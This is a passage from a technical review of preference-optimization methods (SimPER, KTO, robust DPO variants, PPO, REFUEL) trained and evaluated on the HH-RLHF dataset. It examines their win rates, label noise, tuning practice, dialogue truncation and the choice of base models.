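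SimPER is also meant to avoid a problem with DPO, which tends to make both the chosen and rejected replies less likely. As a rejected reply becomes less likely, DPO pushes its probability down harder relative to how hard it pushes the chosen reply's up. The two replies often share words, so the chosen one can lose probability too. SimPER pushes the rejected reply down less as it becomes unlikely. In the runs that Xiao and colleagues plotted, the probability of the chosen replies fell less with SimPER than with SimPO.

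On HH-RLHF, with Pythia-2.8B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, SimPER beat the dataset's chosen replies in about 60% of comparisons, more than DPO, SimPO or IPO did. Xiao and colleagues use this as their test of safety, but a single win rate over both the helpfulness and harmlessness data cannot separate safe replies from useful ones. Most of their evidence comes from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models trained on UltraFeedback. For the base version of Llama 3, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.2% with SimPER, 22.0% with SimPO and 18.2% with DPO. They also tuned every baseline, which makes their case stronger than a single run with default settings would.

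SimPER's 60% and β-DPO's 57% are useful mainly for comparison with the DPO baseline in the same paper. Both papers used the same small model and the same kind of judge, but neither tested the other's method. GPT-4 also changed over time, and the choice of prompts can shift a result by a few points. Even the DPO baseline may not come from a new run. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* gives DPO a win rate of 51.5%, exactly the number Wu and colleagues had published two years earlier. This could be a close replication or a copied figure.

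### Feedback without pairs

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply at a time, which DPO cannot use. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss for such feedback, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula. Each reply has a value

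$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. A desirable reply counts as a gain when its log-probability ratio is above $z_0$, and an undesirable one when its ratio is below. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers give more importance to one kind of feedback, for instance when thumbs-down are rare.

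The logistic function in KTO's loss is flat at both ends, so a reply that the model rates very differently from its label has little effect on training. In DPO, such a reply has the most effect. KTO should therefore tolerate wrong labels better than DPO, but it may also ignore difficult examples that are correctly labelled. Hu and colleagues also caution in the EXPO paper that KTO's training does not compute gradients through every part of the loss, which could in principle keep it from converging.

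Researchers can use HH-RLHF for KTO by splitting each pair into a desirable and an undesirable reply, which turns the 160,800 training pairs into 321,600 separate examples. This changes what the labels mean, because "chosen" only meant better than the other reply. In the record about framing someone for murder, the chosen reply, which asks for homeless friends, would become an example of desirable behaviour. HH-RLHF is thus an awkward test for KTO, since splitting the pairs discards the comparison and gains nothing in return.

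*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared KTO with many other methods on HH-RLHF. KTO's replies beat the SFT model's 59% of the time, compared with 69% for an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences during training. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 57% and 69%. When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, KTO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but did better on ten knowledge and reasoning tests, with an average rank of 2.5 against DPO's 4.7.

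### Losses built for wrong labels

HH-RLHF is an obvious place to study wrong labels, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *ROPO* (2024) works out what random errors do to DPO. Suppose that people prefer one reply with probability $P^*$, and that someone flips each label with probability $\eta$, below one half. The best model under the DPO loss then learns the probability

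$$P_\eta = P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\eta$$

If 90% of people prefer one reply to another and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the model learns a 74% preference for it. Random errors pull every preference towards 50%, and strong preferences shift the most, but the better reply stays ahead. This holds for an ideal model with unlimited data. A real model sees each pair once or twice and may also memorize some of the wrong labels.

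*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a correction, known as rDPO, for cases where the flip rate is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, writes it as

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate and $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels reversed. To see why it works, write $L_+$ for the DPO loss with the correct label and $L_-$ for the loss with the wrong one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L_+ - \varepsilon L_-$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is wrong and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L_- - \varepsilon L_+$. In the average, the $L_-$ terms cancel and $[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2]\,L_+$ remains, which equals $(1-2\varepsilon)L_+$.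 Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves exactly the loss on clean labels.

The formula is ordinary DPO when $\varepsilon$ is 0 and breaks down at 0.5, where the labels carry no information. According to the guide, most real annotation has an error rate between 5% and 20%. The rate in HH-RLHF may well be higher. If the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. But some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, in which case neither label is an error.

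Real labeling mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) faults earlier methods for assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset and estimates a rate for each pair. A small logistic model predicts that rate from the lengths of the replies, how predictable their text is, and how far apart their implicit rewards are. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the language model. A correct label on a difficult pair can look just like a mistake, so the method risks treating it as one.

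### The label-swapping test

Nobody knows which labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, so researchers add errors of their own. The usual test goes like this:

1. Choose a probability $p$.
2. Go through the training pairs and swap the chosen and rejected replies in each with probability $p$.
3. Train one model with DPO and another with the new loss on the same altered data.
4. Compare their win rates, then repeat with other values of $p$.

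*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tests training with the preference labels swapped in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs, using Pythia-2.8B and otherwise nearly the same recipe as the DPO paper. *Provably Robust DPO* runs this kind of test on HH-RLHF and on film reviews. DPO got worse under heavy label noise, while rDPO held up better than both DPO and DPO with label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain.

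The test shows whether a method can withstand errors that are random, independent of the text and, in the case of rDPO, of a known rate. It cannot show whether the method repairs the crowdworkers' own mistakes. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the original labels are already wrong and that the swaps are independent of those errors. The total error rate $\varepsilon$ then satisfies

$$1 - 2\varepsilon = (1 - 2e)(1 - 2p)$$

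With $e$ at 25% and $p$ at 20%, 35% of the labels are wrong. Setting rDPO's $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 recovers, on average, the loss on the original labels, a quarter of which are still wrong. At that setting, rDPO can therefore at best match ordinary DPO on the untouched dataset.

A robust loss that beats DPO at $p = 0$ is more interesting, since the only label errors there are those already in the dataset. But the gain could also come from reducing the influence of extreme pairs, as many robust losses do, which can help a small model even when every label is right. Researchers would have to relabel a sample of the pairs the method treats as likely errors to find out whether it had found real mistakes.

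Some papers run the test on data that differ somewhat from HH-RLHF. *TPMM-DPO* trains a model in three rounds, using a weighted average of the parameters from all earlier rounds as the reference model. The usual approach uses only the model from the previous round, which lets errors accumulate. After the first round, the model generates new replies, the reward model UltraRM-13B labels them, and the researchers swap some of those labels. Most of the label errors in later rounds are therefore ones the researchers added to the reward model's labels.

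With a 10% swap rate, TPMM-DPO beat the SFT model on 68.4% of HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 63.0% when its weights could concentrate on a single earlier model. Preventing this raised the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts only from 57.1% to 58.7%, so most of the benefit of averaging did not carry over.

### DPO against PPO

The DPO paper had no working PPO baseline for dialogue. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Xu, Fu and colleagues, compares the two methods again. It includes a small example of how DPO can go wrong where PPO cannot. There are three possible replies. The data contain one pair, in which the first reply beats the second, and the reference model never gives the third. Both of these models are possible outcomes of training:

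| | Reply 1 (chosen) | Reply 2 (rejected) | Reply 3 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, DPO's loss depends only on the two replies that were judged. The loss reaches its minimum once the rejected reply has a probability of zero, even if the model nearly always gives a reply that nobody has judged. PPO avoids this because the KL penalty is infinite for any reply that the reference model never gives. The example is extreme, since real language models give every text a nonzero probability. But HH-RLHF covers only two replies to each prompt, so DPO gets no direct information about the replies the model would write itself during training.

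This is also the main argument for online training, in which the model learns from its own replies. Hu and colleagues prefer offline training, but they acknowledge in the EXPO paper that this work and others suggest online training often gives better results.

The size of PPO's advantage depends on its reward model. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, summarize the work of Xu and colleagues and a broad comparison by Ivison and colleagues, from the team behind Tülu 2. When trained on the same data, PPO and DPO differed by about 1% on average across benchmarks. With a "gold" reward model, one good enough to serve as the standard of quality, PPO's potential gain was about 10%. A team that has only HH-RLHF to train its reward model on should therefore expect a gain closer to 1%.

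Spangher and colleagues found the opposite order. In their tests on HH-RLHF, DPO beat the SFT model 69% of the time, while PPO beat it 59% of the time. They used the online version of DPO, so the result does not show that training on the dataset's fixed pairs is better than PPO. The result is not evidence against reward models in general either, because REINFORCE with a baseline, an older and simpler reinforcement-learning method that relies on a reward model, also beat the SFT model 69% of the time.

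PPO's 59% is close to the 60% or more that Havrilla and colleagues reported against SFT models, so PPO improves models on HH-RLHF. Whether PPO or DPO is better depends less on their losses than on whether the model learns from its own replies and how good the reward model is.

### What remains after tuning

Ahrabian and colleagues criticize the common practice of tuning a new method but leaving the baseline at its default settings. β-DPO is open to this objection. Wu and colleagues kept the DPO paper's settings for their baseline, although their own tests showed that a low β works better on HH-RLHF. A fixed β below 0.1 might have narrowed the gap between the baseline and β-DPO.

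To see how much tuning matters, Ahrabian and colleagues ran a wide hyperparameter search for each of DPO, SimPO, and their own LN-DPO, which is DPO with each log-probability ratio divided by the reply's length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, another dataset about helpfulness and safety, and used HH-RLHF only for testing, with a reward model as the judge. Their results therefore bear on DPO and SimPO in general rather than on how well either learns from HH-RLHF's labels.

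At their best settings, the three methods were nearly equal. DPO beat the dataset's chosen replies 77.1% of the time, and SimPO beat them roughly 79.5% of the time, a relative increase of about 3%. The best SimPO model won 51% of direct comparisons with the best DPO model and lost 48%. SimPO's replies were also 23% shorter.

The methods differed more when their settings were good but not the best. With each method at the 75th percentile of its runs, DPO won only 44% of comparisons with SimPO, and many DPO runs never improved much on the SFT model. A β of 0.05 gave DPO the best balance between performance and stability. SimPO's advantage in this study was that it is easier to tune, even though it has more settings. A comparison with an untuned DPO would have made SimPO look like a better method outright.

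Spangher and colleagues did train on HH-RLHF, as well as on Reddit summaries. They compared seventeen algorithms in over 3,500 runs and gave each the same computing budget. For every algorithm they tried three values of each of three settings, which they had picked after talking to the methods' inventors. All the models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google model that had already been through SFT. A reward model with 7 billion parameters then compared the results with that starting point:

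| Method | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 68% | 75% |
| KTO | 59% | 57% |
| PPO | 59% | 58% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 58% | 68% |
| IPO | 51% | 69% |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several samples. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, so the model aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected replies instead of widening it indefinitely.

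IPO tied with DPO on summaries but barely improved on its starting point on HH-RLHF. The paper's abstract lists it among the consistently best algorithms, but that is true only of the summaries. Wu and colleagues had found that IPO beat DPO and KTO on HH-RLHF, with Pythia as the base model and GPT-4 as the judge. A method can therefore rank near the top or near the bottom on the same dataset, depending on the base model, the judge and the implementation.

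Small differences in the table mean little. The test used 200 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of over three percentage points. Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a true difference of 25 points would appear as 10. The ten-point gap between DPO and PPO is about twice its standard error. The top three methods on HH-RLHF are indistinguishable.

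Neither study included β-DPO, TYPO, EXPO, SimPER or any of the losses designed to handle wrong labels. The evidence for those methods on HH-RLHF comes mainly from the people who proposed them.

There are good practical reasons for the usual small experiment. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to compare three methods, enough for about 5,000 runs of the DPO paper's HH-RLHF experiment at 17 GPU-hours each. Few university groups have the resources for a full search, but a shared dataset lets them change one part of the loss while keeping the model, data and judge the same. Wu and colleagues were able to separate the effect of filtering from that of a varying β this way. Researchers can also reject a loss that fails such a test without using much computing time.

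Comparing two losses under the same settings is fair only if those settings suit both. In the search by Spangher and colleagues, the best learning rate on HH-RLHF was one ten-millionth for DPO and one millionth for IPO. The DPO value was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have done better. A researcher who runs both losses at one millionth, the rate used in the DPO paper, would be using the best tested rate for IPO but ten times the best tested rate for DPO.

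## How multi-turn dialogues are cut down for training and testing

In about two thirds of HH-RLHF records, the assistant has replied at least once before the two candidate replies. Researchers therefore have to decide which part of the conversation counts as the prompt and what to discard when the text is too long.

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) first removed dialogues with more than five turns or with very long messages, which left about 156,000 of the 160,800 training pairs. They counted one human message and the assistant's reply as a turn.

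| Turns in the dialogue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records | 31.4% | 28.7% | 25.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Their filter removed only 3% of the training pairs, so the single-turn share of the full training set must be between 30% and 34%. Because workers compared two replies at every turn, a conversation normally produced a single-turn record, a two-turn record and so on. If every conversation followed this pattern, about four in five reached a third turn and two in five reached a fourth.

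### From a record to a training example

In an invented record with three turns, a user asks for a quick dinner to share with their daughter, who is allergic to peanuts. The assistant suggests a stir-fry and asks what is in the fridge. The user lists chicken, peppers and noodles, and the assistant explains how to fry them. The user then asks what sauce to add. The chosen reply recommends soy sauce with honey, ginger and lime, while the rejected reply recommends satay sauce, which contains peanut butter.

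In both the chosen and the rejected text of the record, a label before each message shows whether the human or the assistant is speaking. The usual conversion has four steps:

1. Find the last assistant label in each text.
2. Treat everything up to that label as the prompt $x$. Here it contains five messages, including the one about the allergy.
3. Treat what follows the label as the reply, $y_w$ in the chosen text and $y_l$ in the rejected one.
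4. Feed the model the prompt and the reply together, but compute the loss only on the tokens of the reply.

Software can also find the prompt by comparing the two texts. A script that Hugging Face wrote for HH-RLHF compares them character by character and keeps the opening they share. Two replies may begin with the same words, so the script then cuts the shared text back to the last assistant label. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes a general function that extracts the shared prompt from preference data.

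Another convention is to use the first message as the prompt and all later messages as the chosen or rejected text. The user qxakshat received this advice after asking how to prepare such data in *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. Under this convention, the "reply" in the dinner example would include two earlier assistant messages and two user messages.

For DPO this makes no difference, as long as the two texts differ only at the end. Write $x_1$ for the first message and $m$ for the messages between it and the final reply $y$, so that the full prompt $x$ is $x_1$ followed by $m$. The log-probability ratio of the longer text splits into two parts:

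$$h_\theta(x_1,\, m\,y) = h_\theta(x_1,\, m) + h_\theta(x,\, y)$$

The first part is the same for the chosen and rejected texts, so it cancels in DPO's loss.

Other training steps lack this protection. SFT on the longer text would teach the model to imitate the user's messages as well as the assistant's. SimPO divides by length, so the shared messages would dilute the difference between the two replies about sauces.

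### What training on the last turn leaves out

According to Gao and colleagues, researchers commonly apply single-turn methods to HH-RLHF by training on only the last reply, as the DPO paper did. The earlier replies usually have comparisons of their own in other records, so a model trained on the whole dataset still learns from first, second and third replies.

However, the model in training never has to continue from its own earlier replies. In the dinner example, one of Anthropic's models suggested the stir-fry and explained the cooking, and the model in training only continues from there. Once people use the trained model, every earlier assistant message in the conversation is its own. Those messages may be vaguer than Anthropic's, contain mistakes or take the conversation in a different direction. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift. Because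 of it, a model can reach a low loss on recorded conversations and still do badly in conversations that include its own replies.

The mismatch may be worst in the harmless part, where workers steered conversations towards harmful replies. A model that would have refused the first request trains on later turns of a conversation in which the assistant complied.

Training on the last turn also does not account for a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. When a user wants a recipe, asking what is in the fridge doesn't provide one, but it makes the next answer better. The worker comparing two replies may have considered this but could not know how the conversation would continue, and DPO learns only from the worker's choice.

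### Testing only on first messages

More than two thirds of the pairs that Rafailov and colleagues trained on were multi-turn dialogues, which their single-turn test left out. The introduction to DPO in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still quotes their abstract's claim about "single-turn dialogue". TRL is a library for training models on preferences and is separate from trlX.

If the test set has the same mix of lengths as the training set, the restriction still leaves about 2,700 prompts, which is plenty for estimating a win rate. It also takes roughly one prompt from each conversation, so the test doesn't count several versions of the same opening. And the model never has to continue from another assistant's bad reply.

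But the test does not measure whether a model uses what the user said earlier in a conversation. The three-turn dinner record would not appear in it. The opening request might, but it mentions the allergy in the same message the model has to answer. A model whose replies failed to account for the allergy two messages later would get the same win rate as one whose replies did. Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue results therefore provide no evidence about how models perform in longer conversations.

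### Dropping long records

Long texts take up a lot of memory, so many researchers remove them before training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* proposes CW-PO, which gives each pair a weight according to how confidently a small model can label it. The paper's 512-token limit left 35,908 harmless and 34,873 helpful training pairs from HH-RLHF, or 70,781 in total. (The main text states the rule backwards, as removing records with fewer tokens, but the appendix has it the right way round.)

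The paper's filter does not show that more than half of HH-RLHF is longer than 512 tokens, because the paper does not name the splits it started from. It cannot have started from the full helpful part, which has 118,263 training pairs. The filter would have had to remove 70% of them, and if 70% of the records were over 512 tokens, the average length would be at least about 360 tokens, even if all the others were empty. Chehbouni and colleagues found an average of only 252 tokens for a helpful prompt and its chosen reply together.

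The counts are consistent with the experiment having started with only part of the dataset. Anthropic's first phase of data collection produced about 44,000 helpful comparisons, and the released harmless part has 42,537 training pairs. From those totals, the filter would have kept about four fifths of each. The first-phase helpful data are easy to get separately because Hugging Face's script for HH-RLHF is set up to produce a dataset named "helpful-base". Judging from these counts, most of the roughly 90,000 missing pairs were probably never in the experiment, and length explains perhaps 15,000 of them.

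A 512-token limit still removes a larger share of the records with many turns, because they tend to be longer. The paper applies the same limit to its test data, so its results cover mainly shorter conversations. All of its methods train on the same filtered pairs, which makes the comparison between them fair. But the paper includes no run without the filter, so it does not measure how filtering affects performance.

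### Cutting long records to fit

A researcher can also keep a long record and cut off part of it. Two popular training libraries have opposite defaults for this. TRL's DPO trainer keeps the first 1,024 tokens of the combined prompt and reply, while EasyDeL keeps the end. TRL's trainer for CPO, a method related to DPO, has by default kept the end of an overlong prompt. Two people who run "DPO on HH-RLHF" with the same length limit can therefore train on different text.

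On HH-RLHF, a limit of 1,024 tokens should rarely matter, since a prompt and chosen reply together average 228 tokens. Lower limits matter more, and *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* cuts the chosen and rejected texts to 300 characters each. It also drops pairs in which the two texts are identical or either has fewer than 20 characters.

At about four characters per token, 300 characters are roughly 75 tokens. The average chosen reply in the helpful part has 85 tokens, so a typical helpful example loses its whole prompt and the start of the reply.

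The cut also causes a problem for DPO, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in its derivation only if both replies have the same prompt. When the replies differ in length, the last 300 characters start at different points in the conversation. If the code treats the remaining earlier text as the prompt, the two prompts differ and the terms no longer cancel exactly. If it scores all 300 characters as one text, the loss depends partly on which part of the earlier conversation was kept.

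The 300-character cut matters less in this paper than it would elsewhere, because the paper tests a theory of how quickly DPO converges when several machines hold separate data. The experiments use DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters, and the paper reports training loss and gradient size, not reply quality. The results can therefore support the theory without showing that the model became a better assistant. The paper does not measure the effect of the cut against a longer limit.

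The table applies each rule to a short and a long version of the dinner conversation to show how much the choice of rule can matter. The short version has about 125 tokens. In the long version, the assistant's second message is a detailed recipe, which brings each text to about 560 tokens. The final reply takes up at most 35 of those.

| Rule | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the last turn, with no limit | Everything remains | Everything remains |
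| Test on single-turn prompts only | Record left out | Record left out |
| Drop records over 512 tokens | Everything remains | Record left out |
| Keep the first 512 tokens | Everything remains | Allergy remains, both final replies disappear |
| Keep the last 512 tokens | Everything remains | Both final replies remain, allergy disappears |
| Keep the last 300 characters | Allergy disappears | Allergy disappears |

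If keeping only the first 512 tokens of a long dialogue cuts off the final replies, the chosen and rejected texts become identical. This wastes the record but does no other harm, because DPO's margin is then exactly zero, the loss stays at 0.69, and the pair does not change the model.

Keeping the end is riskier, because the model still learns from the pair after the reason for the choice has been cut. The remaining text doesn't explain why soy sauce is better than satay, but DPO still makes the satay reply less likely, and the model may learn to avoid peanut sauces for everyone. The worker's label was correct, but it looks arbitrary in the shortened record, and methods that search for wrong labels might flag it as an error.

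### Training on whole conversations

Gao and colleagues developed a method called REFUEL to deal with the mismatch between recorded conversations and the model's own. It is a reinforcement-learning method and needs a reward model that can score a whole conversation. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Pick a turn $h$ at random and let the current model hold the conversation up to that point.
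2. Have the model write two different replies, $y_h$ and $y_h'$, to the same conversation so far, $s_h$.
3. Continue both versions to the end, with the model writing all the assistant's messages.
4. Score both finished conversations with the reward model. Call the scores $R$ and $R'$.
5. Update the model so that the change in its preference between the two replies matches the difference in score.

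With $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of the round and $\pi$ for the updated one, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h' \mid s_h)}\right) - (R - R')\right)^2\right]$$

The number $1/\eta$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. Gao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 for HH-RLHF. If one conversation scores −4 and the other −5, the loss is zero when the update has raised the log-probability of the first reply by 1 more than that of the second, which multiplies the odds of the first reply against the second by about 2.7.

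A single pair of scores is a noisy measure of which reply was better, because later turns in the conversation also affect the scores. On average, though, the difference between the scores equals the difference in the reward the model can expect after each reply. A reply that asks what is in the fridge can therefore be rewarded for the better recipe that follows.

Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far REFUEL can fall short of another model. After $T$ rounds of conversations with $H$ turns, the gap in expected reward is at most of the order of

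$$H\sqrt{1/T} + H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in fitting the reward differences. $C$ is large if the other model often produces conversations that the trained model rarely reaches. The guarantee therefore weakens as conversations get longer, and it covers only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. The proof also assumes that training starts from a model that picks its replies uniformly at random, but nobody starts from such a model in practice.

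### Results on HH-RLHF

Gao and colleagues kept only the human messages from HH-RLHF's recorded dialogues and had the model write all the assistant's replies. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained only its last four layers, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's whole dialogues with the original model's.

They compared REFUEL with two single-turn methods. REBEL fits differences in reward with the same kind of loss, and RLOO is a simpler form of reinforcement learning. Each trained in several ways, always on final or later replies that the model had written itself:

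| Earlier replies | Replies trained | RLOO | REBEL or REFUEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last only | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| The model's own | Last only | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Recorded | Any turn | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| The model's own | Any turn | – | 82.8% (REFUEL) |

REFUEL had the highest win rate, but it beat the best alternative by only 2.6 points, and with 500 test dialogues the standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 2.5 points. When the model trained only on the last reply, letting it write the earlier replies gained less than one point. These HH-RLHF results are therefore only weak evidence that recorded histories do much harm.

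Because the human messages are fixed, the user cannot react to what the model writes, which may hide some of the harm. In one test dialogue, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school and then adds "i guess a specific one", apparently in answer to a question from the original assistant. In the new dialogues, both models had just refused to suggest any pranks, so that message makes little sense.

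The experiment also leaves out the usual way of training on HH-RLHF, in which the history and both candidate replies all come from the dataset. Gao and colleagues tested that only on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B played the user there and could respond to what the model wrote. The figures are win rates against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
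|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, everything recorded | 51.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO, own last replies | 56.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO, own last replies and history | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

DPO on recorded data barely improved the first reply and made later ones worse than the original model's. Most of the improvement across the DPO versions came from training on the model's own final replies, which added almost six points on average. Also using the model's own conversation history added another two. REFUEL was slightly behind the two better versions of DPO on the first turn but clearly ahead by the fifth.

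The length of the training dialogues explains some of this. In the fully recorded data, 77% of the dialogues had one turn and fewer than 5% had four or five. For REFUEL, and for DPO with its own history, about 40% had four or five turns. Models trained on more long conversations had an advantage late in the test, regardless of who wrote the earlier replies. HH-RLHF is in between, at about 15%, so the drop after the first turn might be smaller for a model trained on it.

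## Small base models and imitation of the chosen replies

After shortening the dialogues, many researchers use them to train a model that has fewer than three billion parameters and was already several years old at the time of the experiment. Before preference optimization, they teach the model to imitate the chosen replies, as Rafailov and colleagues did in the DPO paper.

### From DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-8B

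DistilGPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 82 million parameters, is one of the smallest models still in use. Jiang and Sarkar (2026) trained it on HH-RLHF in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, which studies federated training, a method for training one shared model on several machines without sharing their data. Five agents held 120 preference pairs each, with every text cut to 64 tokens, less than half the length of an average prompt. Each agent also had a private LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights meant to capture what was specific to its own pairs. After every three training steps, a server averaged the agents' versions of the shared model but not their adapters.

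After 80 such rounds, pairwise accuracy on the training pairs was about 95% for the models with private adapters, 92% for ordinary federated DPO and 80% for a single model trained on the pooled pairs. With four pairs per step, each agent had gone through its 120 pairs about eight times. Havrilla and colleagues trained a reward model on far more data, and it matched the crowdworkers on only 72% of new pairs, so the 95% accuracy must largely reflect memorized labels. The pooled model also got less training per round, because it processed four pairs at a time while the five agents together processed twenty.

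Jiang and Sarkar were mainly interested in the size of the gradient, which their theory predicts will fall further with private adapters. It fell to about 0.2 with them and to between 0.4 and 0.6 without them. A tiny model is enough to test a prediction about optimization, but the experiment does not measure whether anyone would prefer the resulting replies.

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* trains Qwen3-8B-Base, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as DistilGPT-2. It uses 8,000 of the roughly 160,000 dialogues for training and 2,000 for testing. During training, the model generates two replies to each prompt, and separate reward models determine which is better on each objective, so the preference training doesn't use the crowdworkers' choices or the replies they chose between. Gao and colleagues had also kept only the human messages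 when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so HH-RLHF serves mainly as a source of prompts for these larger and newer models.

| Base model | Released | Parameters | Earlier training | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 2019 | 82 million | Text prediction | Jiang and Sarkar |
| GPT-2 large | 2019 | 774 million | Text prediction | Chehbouni and colleagues |
| OPT-2.7B | 2022 | 2.7 billion | Text prediction | Chehbouni and colleagues |
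| Pythia-2.8B | 2023 | 2.8 billion | Text prediction | The DPO paper and many later ones |
| Gemma 2B | 2024 | 2 billion | SFT | Spangher and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2024 | 8 billion | Full chat training | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2025 | 8 billion | Text prediction | *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* |

A few groups have used larger models. Havrilla and colleagues used models with up to 20 billion parameters, and *KTO* reports results for a 30-billion-parameter Llama trained on a mixture that includes HH-RLHF.

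### Why the models are small and old

The most obvious reason to use a small model is memory. Ordinary training with AdamW, the standard optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 GB for Pythia-2.8B and 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Only the smaller model fits on a single 80 GB GPU, with room for DPO's reference model. Researchers who want a larger model on modest hardware often train only part of it, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

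Training time also grows with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) timed DPO on one H100 GPU. A run took 20 minutes with 1.5 billion parameters and about six hours with 7 billion, even though the 7-billion run trained only a LoRA adapter. Testing 20 methods five times each took 30 GPU-hours at the smaller size and would have taken about 600 at the larger one.

Chehbouni and colleagues chose old models for a different reason. They wanted to know what HH-RLHF teaches a model about safety. Most recent chat models have already learned to refuse dangerous requests, so their refusals after training on HH-RLHF may predate it. GPT-2 large, Pythia-2.8B and OPT-2.7B had no extensive safety training, so the researchers could attribute new refusals to the dataset.

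An old model is therefore well suited to studying the data, but less suited to predicting how the same data would affect a current assistant, which already writes better replies than most of those in HH-RLHF.

### Learning to imitate

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a dialogue by inventing the user's next question. SFT teaches it to answer as the assistant. For HH-RLHF, the usual loss is

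$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{w,<t})\right]$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is token number $t$ of the chosen reply and $y_{w,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives each next token of the chosen reply a higher probability. The rejected reply does not appear in it at all. At this stage the model treats a chosen reply as an example to copy, although the crowdworker only said that it was better than one alternative.

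The recipe is simple enough for a hobbyist to follow. lomahony, a Hugging Face user, uploaded a Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF with one pass of SFT and then one pass of DPO. The repository name lists the base model as Pythia-2.8B, but the description lists Pythia-70m, which is one-fortieth the size. It is worth checking which base model was used before adopting such a model as a baseline.

Chosen and rejected replies mostly come from the same family of Anthropic assistants and resemble each other in style. A model that learns to imitate the chosen ones will therefore probably become more likely to write the rejected ones too. Hong, Lee and Thorne designed a loss to prevent this in *ORPO* (2024). ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, imitates the chosen reply and penalizes the rejected one in a single step:

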